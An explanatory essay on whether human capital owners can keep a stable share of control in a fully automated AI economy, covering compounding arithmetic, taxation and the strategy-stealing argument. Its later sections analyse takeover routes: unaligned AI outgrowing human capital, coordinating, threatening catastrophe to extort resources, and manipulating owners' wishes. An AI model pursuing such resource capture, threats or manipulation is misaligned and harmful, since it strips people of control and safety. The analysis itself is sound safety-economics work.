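# Whether humans can hold a stable share of control by owning capital in an AI economy

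## The argument that human owners keep a fixed share of control

If AI systems and robots come to do nearly all work, most people will earn little or nothing from a job, but they could still draw an income from what they own. AI-run firms would grow quickly, and people who own land, bonds or shares in those firms would live on rent, interest and dividends. Someone who lives on income from property and does no paid work is called a rentier. Heirs to large fortunes already live this way, and in an automated economy everyone might have to.

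People who expect human owners to keep their income often make the stronger claim that they would keep their influence too. A shareholder with a tenth of the votes in a company still has a tenth of the votes after the company has grown a thousandfold. By the same reasoning, if humanity began by owning nearly all capital and reinvested its returns, it would keep deciding what nearly all capital is used for. This claim is about the human share, the fraction of all capital that people own, which can fall even while the total they own rises. If people own 90 of 100 units of capital today and 10,000 of a million some decades later, they have become more than a hundred times richer, but their share has dropped from 90 percent to 1 percent.

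### Why nearly all income would go to owners

Capital here means everything productive other than human labour: machines, data centres, land, software and shares in firms. A country's income divides into a labour share, which people receive as wages, and a capital share, which owners receive as profit, rent and interest. In developed countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent, as the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025).

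That is a historical range, and the share has recently gone as high as 44 percent in American business outside farming.

The share has stayed fairly steady because workers and machines are each less productive without the other. As owners accumulate more equipment per worker, each extra unit adds less to output, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. The return on capital then falls, wages rise, and owners as a group can receive a smaller share of total income. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulation lowers capital's share, and gross substitutes when it raises that share. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, at least in the US, capital does not substitute easily for labour.

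Full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do all work at lower cost than people, would remove this brake, because a robot can use the third hammer. Labour's share of income could then collapse even while pay rises. If wages start at 60 out of an income of 100, and the capital stock doubles ten times while the return on each unit holds steady, capital income grows from 40 to about 41,000. Even if total wages rise tenfold, to 600, the labour share falls from 60 percent to under 1.5 percent.

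The main objection is that some goods are valuable because a person makes them. Trammell examines this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starting with a case that supports it. He imagines a consumer who can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods but at most 1 from human performance. As machines multiply, the labour share still climbs towards 100 percent, because each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction while the supply of performers stays fixed.

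Trammell still expects the labour share to approach zero. One reason is that other things stay scarce too, such as natural beaches. Another is that buyers of some things, such as weapons or lawyers, want more than their rivals have, so they never have enough. Finally, people who spend an evening at a human concert give up an evening of machine-made entertainment that may be far better in every other respect. Trammell describes these arguments as "of varying rigor", which seems fair. But the rentier picture does not require a labour share of exactly zero, because owners would still receive 95 percent of income if wages made up 5 percent.

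### Where the picture comes from

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values* on Overcoming Bias. Most of his students wanted future robots to be weak and low in status, and most of the experts at a workshop he attended thought it very important that robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the larger point. He argued that someone who had to leave their country would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law limited predation, not for a nation of stupid or sickly people or one chosen by its answers to a survey of values. A retiree choosing a country would care less about whether the locals valued their skills, but just as much about the law.

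Hanson continued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, everyone is in the retiree's position. People then mostly need robots "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights", and their best protection is for robots to settle disputes with humans under the same law that robots use among themselves. He concluded only that humanity's "retirement income" should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the new world. This claim is about living standards and leaves open who would be in control.

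The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, summarized Hanson's view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon held that people grow richer as their numbers and ingenuity grow, while Thomas Malthus held that population growth drives wages down to subsistence. In Caplan's summary, cheap intelligent machines push wages to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but humans also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while robots have only their wages. Ownership therefore explains the whole difference between the two groups, and the slogan would no longer hold if robots could save and invest.

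In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) extends the argument to influence. He suggests that if robots did all the jobs, the economy might double every month or so, with asset values doubling about as fast, and people would have to live off assets such as stock, patents and real estate. When investments return more than the economy grows, he argues, a saver can have a "larger fractional influence" on the future than on the present, provided the saver can reliably influence how the returns are spent. He expects robots to make most of the concrete decisions, with humans "perhaps" still choosing high-level policies.

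Trammell and Patel's essay of December 2025 set off the recent debate. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital pushed up wages, but probably right about a fully automated future. In that future, shares of wealth would hold steady only under strict conditions, including equal saving rates and equal returns. Otherwise, ownership of the world would pass to whoever starts richest, saves most and invests best for the long run.

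The essay is about inequality among people and takes no position on whether human property would survive at all. It explores what follows from Piketty's model once AI has made capital the source of growth. Even so, it moves easily from claims about wealth to claims about power. Patel's own summary describes the heirs of today's AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies".

In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identifies unstated assumptions in the essay: that humans remain the main holders of capital, that they stay in control of their decisions, and that property claims hold indefinitely and at any scale. Mowshowitz does not accept these assumptions, but grants that the conclusion is "basic math" if they hold. Guive Assadi defends a modified version of the picture in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), describing a future in which AI systems also own property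 and humans "could be pure rentiers".

### Income, votes and actual control

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "own", which covers a right to receive income from a thing, a legal right to decide what happens to it, and the practical ability to have that decision carried out. A man who runs his own shop has all three. The beneficiary of a family trust may have only the income. She receives a payment every quarter, while a trustee votes the shares and managers choose what the company builds. Her payments can grow for decades without her making any decisions about the business.

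In a footnote, Trammell and Patel sketch an economy in which the state owns all capital and AI entrepreneurs compete to use it. People would receive cash, decide what to consume and take part in politics, but would make no decisions about production. Private shareholders could have similarly little say over production if they kept their votes but could no longer judge what they were voting on. Below, "control" means the practical ability to decide what capital is used for.

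### The six premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument for a fixed share of control needs six premises:

1. Humans own nearly all capital at the start.
2. Human owners reinvest as large a part of their returns as other holders of capital do.
3. Human owners earn the same rate of return as other holders, new industries included.
4. No significant wealth leaks to AI systems.
5. Owning capital gives control over its use.
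6. AI systems and states honour the owners' claims.

The conclusion is that the human share of control stays constant.

The first four premises fix the human share of capital, the fifth turns that share into control, and the sixth must hold for as long as the arrangement is meant to last. Premises 2 and 3, which compare humans with "other holders", matter as soon as AI systems control some capital for ends of their own, because a small rival holding that grows faster can then overtake a large one. If humans owned all capital and none ever passed to other holders, these two premises would be unnecessary, since people could consume half their returns and still own everything that remained.

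Critics dispute each premise. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge challenges the third by citing owners who lost control when the form of capital changed. The premises can also conflict. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi supports the sixth by arguing that AI systems that own property would have reason to respect everyone's property, but giving them property means partly giving up the fourth.

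### Who owns AI systems today

Premise 1 has the firmest support of the six because AI systems are property under present law. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain that an AI system does not own its labour, cannot sell that labour through an enforceable contract, and has no right to keep what it produces. These rights belong to the company that owns the system. Salib and Goldstein want to change this, partly because they expect AI systems to work and innovate better if they can keep some of the proceeds.

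In March 2025 a US federal appeals court rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to register a copyright in a machine-generated work. Part of the court's reasoning, according to Skadden's *Appellate Court Affirms Human Authorship Requirement for Copyrighting AI-Generated Works* (2025), was that the Copyright Act's ownership provision presupposes an author who can legally hold property, which a machine cannot.

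Some states have gone further and barred AI from legal personhood, the capacity to bear rights and duties. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) prohibits governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, weather, plants and other listed things. Idaho and North Dakota had already passed bans. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The immediate effect is small, since AI systems had no such rights to lose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) says the main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

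Legislatures can repeal these laws, and courts may strike them down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's on separation-of-powers grounds, and the case was pending when The Regulatory Review published *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in June 2026. A more immediate gap is that the existing bans do not settle whether AI agents may run companies, as AI Frontiers points out. A corporation is a legal person and can own property, so an AI system barred from owning anything itself might still direct a company with billions in assets. If it did so for its own ends, those assets would be AI-controlled capital even though humans owned the shares. Present law therefore supports premise 1 as a claim about legal title, but gives much less support to it as a claim about who will make the decisions.

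### What survives if a premise fails

The six premises together imply the conclusion, but people might also keep control in other ways, such as through governments, even if their private holdings dwindled. A false premise would therefore defeat this argument without showing that humans lose control. What can still be concluded depends on which premise is false.

The worst case is that premise 6 fails and AI systems or states can take property without consequence. Owners may then lose both their income and their control, however carefully they have saved. A partial failure, such as a heavy tax on capital, could leave people comfortable but with a smaller share of control. If a human electorate controls the tax and the proceeds go to people, however, the tax moves wealth among humans and does not necessarily reduce humanity's total.

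If only premise 5 fails, people may stay rich while AI managers choose what to build and for whom. People still receive dividends, and their share of legal title may not change. This is close to the retirement that Hanson described in 2009, and some people would accept it. But it is precarious, because owners who cannot direct their capital may also be unable to defend their claim to its income.

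A failure of any of the first four premises affects the share of capital that humans hold. If AI systems already control a large part of capital at the start, humans keep only the smaller share that is left, even if the other premises hold. If humans save less, earn less or lose wealth through leakage, their share shrinks over time, though they may still grow richer every year. How quickly it shrinks depends on the gap between the growth rates of human-owned and AI-controlled capital.

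## The arithmetic of a constant share

Premise 2 requires human owners to reinvest as large a fraction of their returns as other holders of capital do. If they reinvest even slightly less, the difference compounds.

Suppose that human-owned capital grows at a rate h and AI-controlled capital at a rate a, with returns compounding continuously. After t years,

human capital ÷ AI-controlled capital = starting ratio × exp((h − a) × t)

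where exp is the exponential function. The human share stays constant only if h equals a, and it heads towards zero if a stays even slightly higher. A holding grows at its saving rate (the fraction of the return that its owner reinvests) times its return. So if everyone earns the same return and no capital changes hands, the share moves only because one side saves more than the other.

### A worked example

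Suppose all capital returns 25% a year, with continuous compounding. Humans start with 99% of it and reinvest 80% of their returns, so their capital grows at 20%. AI systems control the other 1% and reinvest everything, so theirs grows at 25%. The ratio of human to AI capital starts at 99 and shrinks at 5% a year, reaching 1 after about 92 years (the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by 0.05). By then, human capital has grown 96-million-fold.

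With a return of 5%, the growth rates are 4% and 5%, and the two shares become equal after about 460 years, by which time human capital has again grown 96-million-fold. If saving habits stay the same, the return affects only the timing. Cutting it to a fifth cuts both growth rates to a fifth, so the same changes take five times as long.

| Years at a 25% return | Years at a 5% return | Human share | Human capital relative to the start |
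|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 46 | 230 | 91% | 9,800 times |
| 92 | 460 | 50% | 96 million times |
| 138 | 689 | 9% | 940 billion times |
| 184 | 919 | 1% | 9 quadrillion times |

People living through this might not worry for a long time, because halfway to the crossover they still own 91% of everything. At the higher return, their share then falls to 9% within a long lifetime.

The starting share affects the crossover date only through its logarithm, so it matters less than one might expect. If AI systems began with 0.01% of capital instead of 1%, the crossover would come after 184 years. People could delay it equally by reinvesting 90% of their returns instead of 80%.

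### Why the return might not fall

The example assumes that the return on capital stays fixed however much capital accumulates. In today's economy the return would fall, because there would be too few workers to use the extra machines. Under full automation, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles too. Output Y is then a constant A times the capital stock K. Economists call this the AK model, and in it each additional machine earns as much as the first.

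Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, reach the AK model as a limiting case. They treat production as a large set of tasks, a growing fraction of which machines can do. When that fraction reaches 100%, labour drops out of the equation for output. They doubt that the economy is heading towards that limit. While people still do some tasks, accumulating capital makes those people more valuable, so capital can take nearly all income only if automation outpaces accumulation. On their middle estimate of how easily tasks substitute for one another, this would require machines to take over at least 2.4% of the remaining human tasks each year. They infer a pace of about 0.9% from US data for 1970 to 2019. Those data are weak evidence about the current pace of automation, but the 2.4% threshold is useful and not very high.

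High returns may also not last. Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital grows without limit only if its return always stays above depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting, however much capital has accumulated. Rapid progress makes this harder because chips lose value when better ones arrive. If hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn more than 33% a year. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that level and stop accumulation.

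Albrecht may well be right that compounding ends somewhere, but shares can keep changing after growth ends. Suppose the net return falls to 3%. The wealth of an owner who still spends 4% of it each year now shrinks, while the wealth of one who spends 1% keeps growing. Shares settle only if the bigger spenders cut back as their income falls.

### Four conditions for stable shares

Trammell and Patel give four conditions under which relative wealth would hold steady in a fully automated economy: everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return. They have families and countries in mind, but the conditions apply equally to humans as one group and AI systems as another.

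Governments may not tax humans and AI systems equally, and either group could end up paying more. A government that fears AI systems might tax them more heavily. But a government that relies on consumption taxes might collect nothing from them, because an AI system that builds data centres for its own purposes buys no consumer goods. Zvi complains that proposals to tax human healthcare and housing leave AIs untouched and so speed up human disempowerment. That seems too strong if the revenue goes back to people, because the total wealth held by humans then stays the same at first. It would still fall over time if the money moved from people who save to people who spend.

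Shocks probably hurt humans more than AI systems. Trammell and Patel note that family fortunes periodically end in a splurge, and that in an automated world neither the spender nor the heirs could earn the money back. AI systems have no heirs and need not die, although their operators may shut them down or replace them. Shocks that destroy an average of 1% of human wealth a year have the same effect as spending an extra 1% of it each year.

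One reason to doubt the equal returns in premise 3 is that large investors have access to fast-growing private firms. Even when two owners have access to the same investments, their wealth can grow at different rates if one takes more risk. Trammell and Patel bring in the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a risky investment to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means maximising long-run growth.

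Suppose that each year a venture either triples the money in it or loses it all, with even odds. An investor who stakes everything each year has the highest expected wealth but is almost sure to be broke within ten years. Staking half typically produces no growth, because wealth doubles in good years and halves in bad ones. The Kelly stake, which maximizes typical growth, is a quarter. Wealth then rises by half in a good year and falls by a quarter in a bad one, for typical growth of about 6% a year. The wealth of a more cautious investor who stakes a tenth typically grows by about 4% a year.

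Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves equally and can buy the same investments, nearly all wealth almost certainly ends up with those whose risk-taking is close to the Kelly rule. People who live off their savings have good reason to take less risk than that. If humans invested like the cautious investor and AI systems staked a quarter of their wealth, a 99-to-1 human lead would typically disappear in about 225 years, even if both sides reinvested all their returns. Reckless AI systems would go broke, but the survivors would tend to be those that had taken roughly the right amount of risk.

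Trammell and Patel expect the traits that decide who ends up owning the world to include starting wealth, patience, Kelly-like investing and the ability to commit oneself to carrying on. Humans have an enormous lead in starting wealth, but it is hard to see why they would also lead in the other three.

### How much people would save

It is also hard to be sure that AI systems would reinvest everything, as they do in the worked example. An AI system with its own goals would presumably spend resources on them at some point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) model an AI entity that owns all capital and spends part of it on goals that do nothing for people. They assume logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of spending is equally valuable to the spender. The entity then uses up a fixed fraction of its resources each year, which depends only on how patient it is.

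Human owners with the same kind of preferences would follow the same rule, so the human share would hold steady if people were as patient as the AI. If people instead spent 4% of their wealth every year and AI systems spent nothing, human capital would grow four percentage points more slowly than AI capital, and the crossover would come after about 115 years. Because people would be spending a fixed fraction of wealth and not of income, a higher return would not change that date, but it would make them much richer by then. Human capital would have grown about threefold at a 5% return and about 30-billion-fold at a 25% return.

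Fast growth may also lead people to spend more, because someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today. Korinek and Lockwood calculate how heavily people should tax the AI entity's capital to fund their own consumption, which they note is the same problem as deciding how much of one's own wealth to consume. With logarithmic utility and a standard human discount rate, the optimal tax is 4% a year. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, and the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the optimal tax is about 11%.

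The capital of an owner who followed that advice would grow at roughly 7% a year. Against a rival that reinvested everything and grew at 20%, a 99-to-1 lead would last about 41 years. This is a serious problem for premise 2, because owners would lose their share even by choosing the best path for their own consumption.

Smaller obstacles to saving would take much longer to matter. Bond and Kremens divide households into owners and workers, and assume that financial frictions reduce the return workers earn on any capital they hold, which is mathematically the same as making workers more impatient. Studies they cite put the gap in returns at one to three percentage points a year. With their preferred value for how strongly saving responds to returns, workers' consumption would grow between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than owners'. If human-owned capital grew more slowly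 than AI-controlled capital by that much, the crossover would take between 300 and 900 years.

Some humans save nearly everything. In a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel (2026) remarked that Meta's profits could pay for almost any amount of personal consumption by Mark Zuckerberg, yet most of his wealth stays in the company and funds more data centres. Patel expects selection to favour any person, firm or AI system that behaves this way, since whatever accumulates fastest ends up with most of the economy. Imas replied that people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration, and that once they have enough admiration, they turn to projects such as building libraries, or they die. But he accepted that if wealth is concentrated enough, a few exceptions might produce the outcome Patel expects.

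Trammell added that the exceptions already exist and have failed to take over only because heirs squandered their fortunes or foundations spent them. If people lived longer, heirs would squander fewer fortunes. AI may also raise saving, since Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that AI capital shifts income to owners who save a lot. So the average human saving rate could rise, perhaps by a lot, without anyone changing their habits.

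### Why the best savers matter more than the average

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a milder example, in which humans hold 99% of resources and unaligned AI holds 1%. The AI devotes everything it has to influencing the long-run future, while humans devote only a tenth of what they have. Humans are then using 9.9% of all resources for this purpose and the AI is using 1%, so the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged.

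The share held by Christiano's AI stops at about 10%, while the AI systems in the worked example take almost everything, because human spending comes from a different source in each case. If people set aside a tenth of their capital and never touch it, that tenth grows as fast as the AI's holdings, and the ratio of 9.9 to 1 lasts indefinitely. If they instead spend a fifth of the returns from all their capital every year, their share keeps shrinking.

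In the long run, the human share therefore depends on the people who reinvest the largest fraction of their returns, because their capital eventually dwarfs other people's. Suppose that 1% of human capital belongs to people who reinvest everything. Their holdings keep pace with the AI's, so the human share in the worked example never drops below about half. If they start with 10% of human capital, the floor is 91%. Nobody can reinvest everything, but the very rich can come close. A person with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year spends 0.1% of their wealth, and at that rate a 99-to-1 lead would last about 4,600 years.

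Trusts could extend this discipline beyond one lifetime. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and AI might make such commitments easier to enforce. Charitable foundations could also grow, though US law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets each year. That minimum would matter a good deal for a foundation competing with AI systems, although Trammell and Patel call it nearly meaningless in a world of much higher returns. A foundation that earns 25% and pays out 5% reinvests 80% of its returns, like the humans in the worked example.

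If the human share is kept this way, a few dynasties and endowments would own nearly all of it, and most people's part of the world's capital would dwindle. Redistribution would spread the share more evenly, but the recipients would probably spend more of the money, which would tend to lower the saving rate and make humanity's share harder to keep stable. A trust that is not allowed to spend its capital also leaves living people very little to decide, so owning capital through it gives them little control.

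### Taxing the faster saver

Christiano suggests that a majority might offset its loss of share by taxing savers. In the worked example, a 20% tax on the returns of AI-controlled capital would cut its growth from 25% to 20% and hold the human share at 99%, even if the government wasted the revenue. In general, the tax rate needed to hold the share constant equals the fraction of returns that people spend from their own capital. Such a tax is not large by present standards.

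The tax has to fall on the right capital. A uniform tax on all returns slows the growth of human and AI wealth in proportion, so it delays the crossover without preventing it. A flat consumption tax, redistributed equally, does not discourage saving, and Trammell and Patel concede that ownership would still become completely concentrated in the end. A tax aimed at AI systems would require governments to identify AI-controlled capital inside companies with human shareholders. A tax aimed at heavy savers would avoid that difficulty but would also fall on the human trusts and fortunes that do most to maintain the human share.

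Trammell and Patel also consider a minimum rate of spending, which works like a 100% tax on saving above a limit. They admit that some owners would relabel investments such as research as spending. Zvi objects that such a rule could lead to pointless destruction of resources on a vast scale. Defining spending seems especially hopeless in the case of AI systems, whose final goals might be things that look just like investment, such as more computers.

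Capital can also leave a country that raises taxes on it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. The tax would therefore need close international agreement, and countries outside the agreement would grow fastest.

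### Whether a smaller share matters if wealth rises

Someone whose wealth has grown 96-million-fold may not care that AI systems now own half of everything. Zvi argues that how much a person can consume matters most. Zvi would be delighted to accept a thousand times their present wealth and an end to ageing for themselves and their loved ones in a world where others own galaxies, provided the political order was stable. Zvi thinks the best counterargument is that enough wealth soon turns into power.

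In Korinek and Lockwood's model, humans own no capital, but with the 11% tax their consumption still grows by about 7% a year because the capital they tax is growing. This result depends on a government that can collect the tax from an AI entity that owns all the world's capital, and Korinek and Lockwood assume that it can.

The multiples also overstate how much richer people would become. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell pointed out that one robot might turn into a hundred within a year while the number of ballerinas stays the same. The price of robots would then collapse relative to the price of a ballet ticket. A person with 96 million times as many robots would be very rich in anything robots make, but much less rich in human performances or beachfront property.

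The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions whether humans should want to keep their share. Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment, which would be terrible, from a peaceful kind in which people's relative wealth and influence decline while their lives keep improving. Many European aristocrats lived through something similar during industrialisation. Barnett expects advanced AI systems to have rich preferences of their own and sees no good reason to deny them a part in shaping the future just because they are not biological. Barnett argues that if parents can accept that their children will grow up and take over, people can accept this kind of decline too.

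Christiano also feels an obligation to future human generations, but is much less sure when people owe the same to AI. Christiano cares about the share because the total is more or less fixed over the very long run. The resources a civilisation could ever reach depend on facts about distant stars, and a few decades of faster growth hardly change them. Whose preferences will decide how to use those resources is still open. For someone who cares about what the universe eventually contains, a fall from a 99% share to a 50% share means losing about half of what they could have influenced, however rich they become along the way.

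So the disagreement is partly about values and partly about the period in question. People can grow richer on a falling share only while the total keeps growing, and once growth stops, a falling share makes them poorer.

Energy gives a rough idea of when that might happen. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries around 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, and the Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times humanity's use. If capital kept needing as much energy per unit as it does today, the economy in the worked example would need all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 45 years, when humans would still own 91%. It would need the Sun's total output after about 140 years, when humans would own 8%. That 8% would still come with more than a trillion times the energy humanity uses now, so nobody would need to go short unless the population had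 grown enormously. But AI systems would control the other 92%, and growth could no longer make up for any later human losses.

Near such limits, natural resources become the thing worth owning. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn around 5% of income today, and expect that share to approach 100% as technology matures and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Korinek and Lockwood also count radio spectrum and orbital slots among the things nobody can make more of. An AI system can dilute people's share of the world's machines by building more, but it can get land or sunlight that people already own only by buying it or taking it.

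## Whether humans can copy the fastest-growing strategies

Premise 3 requires human owners to earn the same return as other holders of capital, which may include AI systems that invest far better than any person. The best theoretical argument for the premise is that people with more capital than an AI system can use AI systems of their own to do whatever it does to enlarge its holdings.

### The symmetry argument

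Suppose humans hold 99% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI, one that pursues its own goals instead of its users', holds the other 1%. The humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group competes as well as the AI does. Each of the hundred equally strong competitors should then expect to get 1% of whatever is at stake, so the humans together should end up with 99%.

Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017), and Paul Christiano later applied it to competition between humans and AI. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action and receives a share of a fixed total, so the shares always add up to one. Taylor's games are also symmetric, meaning that players who swapped actions would swap shares. The main theorem covers a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1.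 If the coalition knows its opponents' policy, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. For example, a coalition of 99 players out of 100 (k = 100) can secure an expected share of at least 99%.

To prove this, Taylor splits the coalition into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and lets any leftover players act as they like. Each group draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the opponents, so by symmetry each has the same expected share as the opponents. These k equal shares cannot add up to more than one, so the opponents' expected share is at most 1/k and the coalition gets the rest.

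The human groups act independently, so they do not have to coordinate. They also do not need to know more about the world than the AI does, because the guarantee holds however the unknown facts turn out. But they do need to know what policy to copy, which Taylor regards as a major problem. The best way to gather resources depends on where a group is, so the group has to copy how its rival turns circumstances into plans, not the rival's individual moves.

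The theorem's guarantee does not cover a minority. Taylor shows the power of majorities with a game in which each player picks a number, and the players who picked the most popular one split everything. If there are 1,000 numbers, a majority that secretly agrees on a random one takes at least 99.9% on average, because outsiders rarely guess it. So if AI systems ever held more than half of all capital, the guarantee would apply to them, not to people.

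Even a majority can get less than its proportional share. Suppose five players have a dollar each and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. Two of the players are allies and choose different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose 50 cents in total, so their share of the money falls from 60% to 50%. This effect hardly matters while humans hold 99%, but it could matter if their share had already fallen to 60%.

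### The strategy-stealing assumption

Competition over real capital is not a symmetric game with known rules. The 99% conclusion carries over to it only if, for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof technique in game theory.

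Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money. Humans need flexible influence because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that only wants paperclips already knows, but while it is competing it needs money, energy and computers like everyone else. If it turns its resources into paperclips, which it cannot use to compete, it stops growing. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that people then lose only the share the AI started with.

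The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by buying land near power stations and building data centres there, an aligned AI, which tries to do what its human principal wants, can follow the same plan and pay the proceeds to a human. The plan works equally well whoever gets the money. Christiano is less sure about other routes to influence, such as exploiting obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favour one set of values.

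*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the argument with a hedge fund that has a million dollars and accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can divide the rest into nine funds of $100,000, and each can do what the competitor does. This fails if the competitor hides its methods, or if the nine funds lack competent machine-learning engineers to carry them out. But with the competitor's source code and data, they could run the same program without such engineers. A sufficiently skilled fund would only need to be told to make as much money as possible.

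Christiano has something like that skilled fund in mind. The aligned AI uses whatever procedure its rival used to find a plan, instead of watching the rival and imitating it, which might be too slow.

### An owner who only looks passive

In this argument, the human owner does not need to work, but the owner's AI agents have to find investments, run companies, negotiate and guard against fraud as well as any AI system does on its own behalf.

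In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the work but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith thinks people will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI reaches its technological limits. Their values could still compete if AI assistants earned resources and brought them back, although he finds this picture strange.

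People therefore need aligned AI agents to earn equal returns, as well as to be safe. If trustworthy AI agents invest less well than untrustworthy ones, owners must choose between a lower return and the risk of losing everything. Researchers call the cost of making an AI system serve its user an alignment tax. Suppose unaligned systems earn 25% a year, people's trustworthy agents earn 24%, and both sides reinvest everything. With continuous compounding, a 99-to-1 human lead then lasts about 460 years. If trustworthy agents earn only 20%, it lasts 92 years, the same as when people earned 25% but spent a fifth of it. If AI systems triple their capital every year while people only double theirs, the lead lasts 11 years.

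Carlsmith distinguishes this technical disadvantage from the disadvantage of having certain values at all. Owners who refuse to lie or exploit others cannot copy strategies that depend on doing so, even if their agents are completely loyal. The researcher Wei Dai, for example, turned down a chance to invest in the AI company Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans or taking part in work that Dai thought increased the risk of catastrophe. Dai later described this as a failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies.

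Greenblatt (2025) recommends developing AI representatives that are aligned to individual users and can help them manage their wealth and protect their shareholder rights. This may not be enough for small savers, because the symmetry argument is about groups with as much capital as the AI, and a person with $10,000 cannot pay for as much computing as a rival with billions. Small savers would probably have to pool their money, and then they would also depend on the loyalty of whoever managed the pool.

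### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail and considers unaligned AI the most important. Suppose every capable AI system wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one would be a good strategy only for someone who also wanted paperclips. Owners who handed their capital to such a system would lose control of the capital and perhaps ownership of it too. Owners who avoided capable AI would keep both for the time being but earn a lower return.

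AI systems may also coordinate better than people. If their goals are explicit, they can agree on a compromise and run their capital as a single operation, while human co-owners have to work out how to govern what they share. This difficulty would lower the return on human capital even if everyone's ownership were secure. Each of the 99 human groups has to be as united as the AI coalition, though the groups do not need to coordinate with each other. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, each group would have about 80 million members. Christiano does not expect this to be a big problem, because people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways of coordinating.

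An AI system that does not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that cautious owners avoid. The cautious owners earn less while nothing goes wrong, and they still lose their property along with everyone else if those methods cause a disaster. Reckless investors usually ruin only themselves, but an escaped pathogen could harm everyone. Christiano still thinks recklessness matters fairly little, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident.

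Threats endanger property more directly. Suppose AI systems with 1% of resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of all resources. Human owners cannot copy the threat, because they would be threatening to destroy what they want to keep. Giving in would cut the human share from 99% to 50% at once. Even an excellent return on capital would not protect owners against that loss. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is.

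Humans also need food and a habitable environment. An AI agent that serves a person has to keep that person alive, partly so that it can find out what the person wants. A rival with no such dependants could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people rely on. Paying for protection lowers the owner's return, and if protection fails the owner may lose everything. Christiano notes that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complex infrastructure. Human owners would have these weaknesses in addition to their own, because their AI agents would need the same infrastructure.

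It may be easier to change what an owner wants than to rob or kill them. An AI agent that does whatever its owner wants will also carry out a wish that a manipulator has planted. The owner may then keep the title and the full return but lose control, or may sign the property away voluntarily. Owners could protect themselves by avoiding almost all uncontrolled contact with other people, but few would want to live like that.

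A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, may also win converts easily. Its supporters could then gain influence in a way that people with subtler values cannot copy. Christiano thinks this matters more than human fragility because it can do damage before powerful AI exists.

Christiano concludes that the assumption is a good enough approximation to work from, though not strictly true, as long as people then examine the risk from each way it could fail. Zvi Mowshowitz found Christiano's list of possible failures persuasive evidence that the assumption is mostly false, because the unaligned side could gain more influence than its share of resources would suggest, even under nearly ideal conditions. If alignment works, Christiano's view seems reasonable for returns alone, since the remaining handicaps may be small. It is less convincing for threats and manipulation,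 because copying a rival's investment plan doesn't protect against either.

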